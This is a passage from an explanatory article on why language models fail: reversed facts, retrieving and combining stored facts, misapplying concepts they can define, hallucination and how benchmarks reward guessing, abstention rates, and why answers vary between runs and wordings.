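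Changing the training objective also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, against 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. According to *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), diffusion language models, which learn to restore damaged text instead of predicting it from left to right, can also avoid the problem. The same paper reports overcoming the problem in ordinary models by changing only the training data.

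These remedies may not give the model a single record of the fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such training methods on four benchmarks. The models could reverse a fact only if training had explicitly required them to predict the item they would later have to name. Measurements of the models' internal numbers suggested that the two directions were stored separately, like unconnected entries in the simplified table.

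The 33% figure comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence about models of late 2026. The Tom Cruise question, like the one about "strawberry", is now too familiar to be a good test. A model that reasons in writing can sometimes work around the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible text online has numbers before and after each verse, while the sentences of a novel are not numbered.

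### Storing a fact so that a question can reach it

A model may fail to retrieve a fact even when the question follows the order in which the model learned it. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Each biography had six sentences, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

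After this pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half the people, which taught it what a question looks like. They then tested it on the other half, where it had to get the answers from what it had stored during pretraining.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
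| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered nine out of ten questions wrong. A model more than five times the size, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the six facts from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the classifier could only guess the employer until the word just before it, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta". A question about Anya's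 employer includes her name but none of the other details that lead to the answer. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read all six facts as soon as the name appeared. Shuffling the facts probably has this effect because the name is then the only detail that reliably comes before the employer.

When some people had several differently worded biographies, the model also answered better about people with only one. Adding questions and answers to pretraining helped too, raising accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person. Real training text contains many retellings of well-known facts and many questions with answers, so large models should be able to retrieve such facts easily. The experiment suggests they may have more trouble with a fact that one web page states and a hundred others copy word for word.

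### Using a fact without writing it down

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models that could already state nearly everyone's birth date and major to answer questions that required one more small step. Some questions were about birth months. Others asked which of two people had the luckier major, based on "luckiness" scores the researchers had invented for 100 majors. The model either answered at once or first wrote the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music". The table shows the results after training on questions about 50,000 people.

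| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model needed training questions about 10,000 people to reach 76% accuracy at saying whether someone's birth month was odd or even without first writing out the month, even though there are only 12 months to classify. When comparing majors, it did barely better than chance even after 2.5 million training examples. Training on examples with the facts written out did little to improve its answers when it had to respond without writing them out.

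The small step itself was easy. In the trial with 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and otherwise had an even chance, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%

The measured figure was 94.2%, so nearly all the errors came from recalling the wrong month. The models struggled to use a stored fact before it had appeared as text. In some cases a model could give a full birth date but not the year alone, because its training text always put the month and day first.

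GPT-4 had related trouble with real people. It could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but when it had to say immediately which of two was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Writing out the dates first could fix the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 did worse on the narrower group because the training data had fewer examples. Another possible reason is that a rough idea of someone's era is enough to separate people born 30 years apart, but not three.

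### Joining two facts silently

Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the second lookup depends on the answer to the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research showing that models often fail such questions even when they answer each part correctly on its own.

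A model can also answer correctly without using the facts a question depends on. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because that country often appears in text about her, without using the year 1984. They therefore left out questions whose first and last items (here, Johansson and the United States) might have appeared together in training.

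*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts when they didn't write out intermediate steps. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned, for instance a made-up person's favorite programming language and a fact about that language.

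*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports, from a study of models' internal numbers, that a model often finds the linking item, here the number 86, but its later layers don't use it. A likely reason is that the model processes each token through its layers once, in order. If it finds 86 only halfway through, it can use the link from 86 to radon only if that link is stored in a later layer. Ordinary text seldom requires the link to be there, because a sentence about element 86 usually states the number, and the model can look up the element in an early layer. Writing "86" as part of the answer solves the problem because the number then enters the first layer as a token.

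More recent models are better at joining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tested models this way on real facts they already knew. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two. If each join succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, Gemini would get 36% of the three-hop questions right and Opus 4 about 10%, which is close to the measured results. This suggests that each further unwritten step adds another chance to fail, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

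Storage can't be the whole problem, because base models can fail even when the facts they need are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

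These base models each cost roughly $100,000 to train, and they barely learned the skill from a trillion tokens of carefully filtered text. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn it. He recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, so that the model learns to combine facts while it is still learning them.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and it said so when asked whether the word rhymed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) named such failures after Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them.

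Their definition starts from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Let f be a way of interpreting a concept, which marks each possible example or statement x as valid or invalid, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation a person might have,

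if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. It then makes mistakes that no person who passed the same test would make, so the test isn't a valid measure of the model's understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could apply concepts they could define. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. They then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly, which they called the "potemkin rate". This rate was 0.55 for judging whether something was an example of the concept, 0.40 for producing an example and 0.40 for editing one.

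The first of those figures, for judging examples, is double the actual error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing on this yes-or-no task would score 1. The models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, so the models failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same models to classify what they had written. The score for this test is also doubled, so the average of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, only 0.03. Reasoning didn't help with everything, though. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, had the lowest potemkin rate for judging examples but tied for the highest for editing them.

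The main criticism is of the assumption that people who can define a concept correctly understand it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that students can and do memorize definitions and standard problems without understanding them deeply. If so, the models' failures look more like human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this. When they also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its later performance improved only modestly. To argue that the tasks weren't too hard for people, they show model errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but human scores on the same tasks would be stronger evidence.

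The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, but a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, so some of the errors could be occasional slips. The results still show that, for models of 2024 and early 2025, a correct definition of a concept was a poor guide to whether the model could apply it. This is less surprising given that models are trained on text, which repeats the definition of a sonnet many times in much the same words, while writing a new sonnet requires following the rules with different words.

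### Are the models disorganized inside?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest a more general cause, which is that ordinary training tends to produce networks that give the right outputs but are poorly organized inside. An ability that should exist once, such as adding, may exist as several disconnected pieces that work in different contexts. They call this fracture. Abilities that should be separate may also interfere with one another, which they call entanglement. They compare the result to a computer program in which someone has copied the same routine into many places and altered each copy slightly.

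Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and giving its color. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred such networks by repeatedly choosing images they liked, with no fixed target, and one line of descent produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that is also used to train language models.

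The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and changing any one parameter just distorts the picture. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

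This shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structures, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The trained network had only one picture to reproduce, so a rule that also worked for other faces would not have helped it. A language model has to predict trillions of tokens with a limited number of parameters, so it benefits from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many pictures might produce a more unified network, and leave that experiment to others.

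The evidence cited for language models is mainly behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. It also changed "am" in the sentence to "are" to agree with the new subject. That error could equally come from the tendency to produce likely text that McCoy and colleagues described.

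Kumar and colleagues argue that GPT-4's success with the chickens doesn't rule out fracture, since the trained network also drew a perfect skull. But if mistakes support the hypothesis and correct answers don't count against it, testing it requires looking inside the model. They cite some studies that do this. One found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello followed a large collection of narrow rules, and another found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by rough estimation. These are signs of patchwork, but neither study had a second, tidier network with the same outputs for comparison, which is what made the skull example persuasive.

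Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, using ordinary gradient descent throughout. When each person had only one biography, the models tied facts to the surrounding sentences and couldn't retrieve them to answer questions. With five varied biographies per person, they tied nearly all the facts directly to the person's name. So ordinary training can organize facts well if the data is varied enough, although the reversal experiments suggest that even then a model may store each direction of a fact separately. Kumar and colleagues are most concerned about areas where data is scarce, such as the frontiers of science, because a model there has few different examples to learn from that two cases are the same.

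## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

Often a model doesn't have the fact and makes one up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The word usually refers to invented facts, but Hu and colleagues also use it for advice such as walking to the car wash. Hallucinations can do harm because they look just like correct answers. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research that cited invented court cases.

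Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some of these errors unavoidable in a base model, and that most tests then reward a model for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

The argument begins with a task that seems easier than writing. A program receives a statement, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", and must classify it as valid or invalid. Half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones, so blind guessing would be wrong half the time.

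Any language model can take this test, because it gives a probability to every piece of text. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. For any base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

g ≥ 2j − |V|/|E| − δ

where g is the share of the model's own statements that are false, j is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Here, δ compares how often the model produces the statements above the threshold with how often people write them.

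Take 1,000 people, each with one true birthday and 364 false ones. That makes 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Suppose a model mentions everyone equally often and has learned 800 of the birthdays but nothing about the other 200. It gives each of the 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each remaining person it has to spread 1/1,000 over 365 dates, so every date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The model therefore rejects 200 of the 1,000 true statements. It makes no mistakes on the false ones, so its error rate over both halves of the test is 10%. The inequality then gives

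g ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%

The true figure is 19.9%, because the model talks about the 200 unknown people a fifth of the time and, when it does, picks the wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

This model could avoid every error by never stating those 200 birthdays. All of its output would then come from the 800 known statements, which make up only 80% of what people write. That makes δ 20%, and the inequality no longer implies any errors. Pretraining discourages this solution because the loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to something people write. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ isn't zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so ordinary training should keep δ small.

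The proof doesn't depend on the type of network or on predicting one token at a time. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements, but real text contains many, which should only add to the errors. The inequality is uninformative when there are few ways to be wrong. If a question has one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and cancels out the rest of the bound, so Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

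Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

A model will be bad at telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't work it out if the date wasn't in its training data. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary.

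Alan Turing devised a method that can help estimate how many facts a training text leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. When many species have been seen only once, there are probably many others that the birdwatcher hasn't seen yet. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The birthdays that appear once help estimate how many are missing from the text, and aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

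The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

g ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays). If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, so for arbitrary facts in a large dataset, the best achievable error rate is about s.

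More training text may not lower s, the share of facts that appear only once, by much, because a bigger collection adds new obscure facts as well as repeats of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data this share stays about the same as the dataset grows. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts it writes.

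### Errors about well-documented facts

The same reasoning does not explain hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and give the titles of books and articles as an example. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes, yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

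The general inequality still applies to these errors, but it only links two error rates and doesn't explain why either is high. Kalai and colleagues discuss other causes, including falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and models poorly suited to a task such as counting letters.

The result about rare facts also doesn't explain the reversal curse, where the training text clearly contains the fact. It may even overestimate how well models learn facts that do appear. Kalai and colleagues' best possible model can use a fact after a single example, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models usually couldn't answer questions about a person from a single biography. The theory explains errors about obscure birthdays well, but it is a much less complete account of hallucination in general.

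### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate each answer, and its rating scale may still put "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains invented facts.

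They propose that tests charge for mistakes and tell the model how much. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

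which is positive only when p is above 75%. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Cost of a wrong answer | When answering pays | 10% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such rules. They think adding specialized hallucination tests would do little good, because on the tests developers care about most, a model that admits uncertainty would still score lower than one that guesses.

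Declining to answer can greatly limit a model's score on Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a popular test of factual knowledge. The score is the share of 1,000 short questions that a model answers correctly. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, so it could not have scored above 18% however much it knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that "an uncertain guess is far more useful to me" than an admission of ignorance. Among the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction makes the test a fairer measure of knowledge, but a developer who wants a high score on it still has no reason to teach a model when to decline.

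Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not that this is why models guess. Showing that would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results. The birthday example suggests that changing the instructions won't be enough to stop the guessing, since DeepSeek-V3 guessed even when the prompt told it to answer only if it knew the answer.

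### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. They traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku through "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. The model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although no known athlete has that name. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

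In the chat, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model activated features for familiar names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, once choosing chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave vague replies.

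This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the model lacks the facts needed to answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which was enough to block the default refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. A partly familiar name may therefore be more likely to produce a false answer than a completely unfamiliar one.

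This explanation is only partial. The researchers studied one small model on a few prompts, and they often had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to change the answer. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Still, the explanation fits well with Kalai and colleagues' theory, in which pretraining naturally leads models to guess and a later stage has to teach them when not to.

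### The seahorse emoji

There has never been a seahorse emoji, but many people remember one, and in 2025 chatbots also claimed that it existed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 had great difficulty when asked about the emoji and that Claude did little better. GPT-5 often stated confidently that the emoji existed, produced a different animal, pointed out the mistake and tried again.

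The model falsely believed that a seahorse emoji exists. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, who says that models may have picked up the belief from people who hold it, or may have inferred it as people do, since so many other sea creatures have an emoji. Someone did propose a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. The false claim was fairly common, and people seldom have a reason to write that an emoji doesn't exist, so the error didn't come from a rare fact missing from the text.

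The model then tried to write the emoji, and *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of what went wrong. Before a model outputs a token, its last layers build a list of numbers that should resemble the stored numbers for that token. For a seahorse emoji they build something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", just as they would for a fish. But no seahorse emoji token exists, so the final step picks the closest existing token. Nothing in the earlier layers signals that the match will be poor. The model gets evidence of the error only when the wrong emoji appears in its own text, which would explain why it so often corrected itself and then failed again.

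The known-name mechanism may also have contributed, because "seahorse" and "emoji" are both very familiar words, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Questions that assume something exists

The request for a seahorse emoji rests on a false premise. To study such premises, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, invented 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by combining pieces of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated.

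Six widely used open models, all fairly small, wrongly accepted an invented concept 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. When asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists, they gave an answer 33.4% of the time. The models could therefore often recognize that something was unfamiliar, but did so much less reliably when the question implied that it existed. Wu and colleagues found something similar with impossible planning requests. Part of the cause may be sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

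Differences between models were larger than differences between questions. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 gave an answer 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3%, although they are similar in size. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models and found that larger models, reasoning models and specialized medical or legal models often did no better than small general ones.

The scoring is strict, because any reply that doesn't decline counts as a hallucination. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so it is sensible for a model to explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug. Claiming that a doctor first described the condition in 1974 would be a much worse error, but the benchmark counts both the same. Some of the terms may also exist under slightly different wording. For both reasons, the comparison between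 the two kinds of question is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

### Current rates

The most up-to-date figures on hallucination come from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than being wrong. Each answer is correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a). The two main measures are

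net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, so a model with a rate of 50% may be wrong on only a small part of the test. The table therefore also gives the share of all questions each model answered wrongly, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
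|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | About 57% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the progress in a year is probably even greater than it looks. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model. It still answers about one question in eight wrong, and when it doesn't answer correctly, it is more likely to state something false than to decline. The questions are hard, so errors on everyday ones should be much rarer.

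Google's models changed in a different way. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and almost never declined. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists, so they answer at most 4% of the test's questions wrongly.

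That caution also makes them miss some correct answers. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have more than 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that limits its accuracy to about 66%, at least 13 points below Fable's. Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Fable scores higher when each error subtracts one point, as in the net score. If each error subtracted three points, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it with any accuracy above roughly 49%.

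In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they weren't always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it more often declined to answer. In the current results, LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. How well a model abstains seems to depend mainly on how its developers train it.

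### Declining and searching

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, or 40%. If it also declines 30 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 20/80, or 25%, although it makes exactly as many false statements as before. The net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, would drop from 30 to 0. But the net score can also favor a model that declines too often. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

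Abstention is useful only when models decline the right questions, and the evidence on this is less encouraging than the low rates suggest. Jung and Gonen found that the models most likely to decline questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so some of their apparent caution may be a general reluctance to answer.

When a model rightly says "I don't know", the user still lacks the fact, but this is better than a false answer that could do harm. The user can then look elsewhere, and so can a model with a search tool. Search lets the model read a fact instead of recalling it, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because it could check its answer against the text. They also think it makes sense for a model to consult a database of facts that were in its training text, since it may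 not have stored them all.

Search has limits too. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Searching well also takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. A model also has to detect that it lacks the answer before it can search. If a half-familiar name can suppress a refusal, as Karpathy's did, it may well suppress a search too.

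## Why does one model give different answers to the same question?

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of its ten further attempts at the car-wash question, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The parameters don't change between attempts, but the answers can vary because of the random choice of tokens, rounding in the server's arithmetic, or small changes in how the user asks.

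### Random sampling

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "drive", but a model gives "walk" a probability of 88% and "drive" 12%. At a temperature of 1, it answers "drive" about one time in eight. At 0.5 it does so about one time in 55, and at 0 it never does. In this case, lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more repeatable but less often correct.

In a longer answer, each draw affects all the later ones. An answer that happens to begin with the short distance will probably go on to discuss walking, while one that begins with the car may end by recommending driving.

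### Rounding on a busy server

Some of this variation remains in practice even at a temperature of 0, which should remove it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines traced the remaining variation to the way servers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

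A model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same question depending on how many other people are using it. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Another common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause for language models. The same multiplication of two large tables of numbers, run 1,000 times, gave exactly the same result every time.

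The differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long answer has many such places. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. In a test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

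Both birthplaces are correct, so the text of an answer can change without affecting whether it is right. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when they repeated a question at a temperature of 0, one answer was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

### Different words for the same question

Models answered less consistently when a question was reworded than when it was repeated verbatim. Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions on facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, a pair of answers was more likely to include one right and one wrong if the wordings differed, by more than chance would explain.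 On the misconception questions, this happened in 6.6% of Qwen3 8B's answer pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of those with different wordings.

Another model rewrote the questions, so some versions may have differed slightly in meaning. People who checked a sample agreed with the automatic check for equivalence on 97% to 98% of pairs, which suggests that changes in meaning explain only a small part of the difference. All four models are more than a year old, and two are small, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

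Repeating a prompt word for word can't show how much a model's answers depend on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose 20 genes from the same experimental data. Their choices barely changed when a prompt was repeated, but they differed between two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Those prompts had slightly different emphasis, so the models may have been responding partly to a real difference in the request.

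### The order of the options

In a multiple-choice test, the order of the options shouldn't matter. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, moved the options through every position and counted the questions on which a model didn't choose the same option each time. They ran the test at temperature 0, using MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Changed its answer, MMLU | Changed its answer, ARC-Challenge |
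|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

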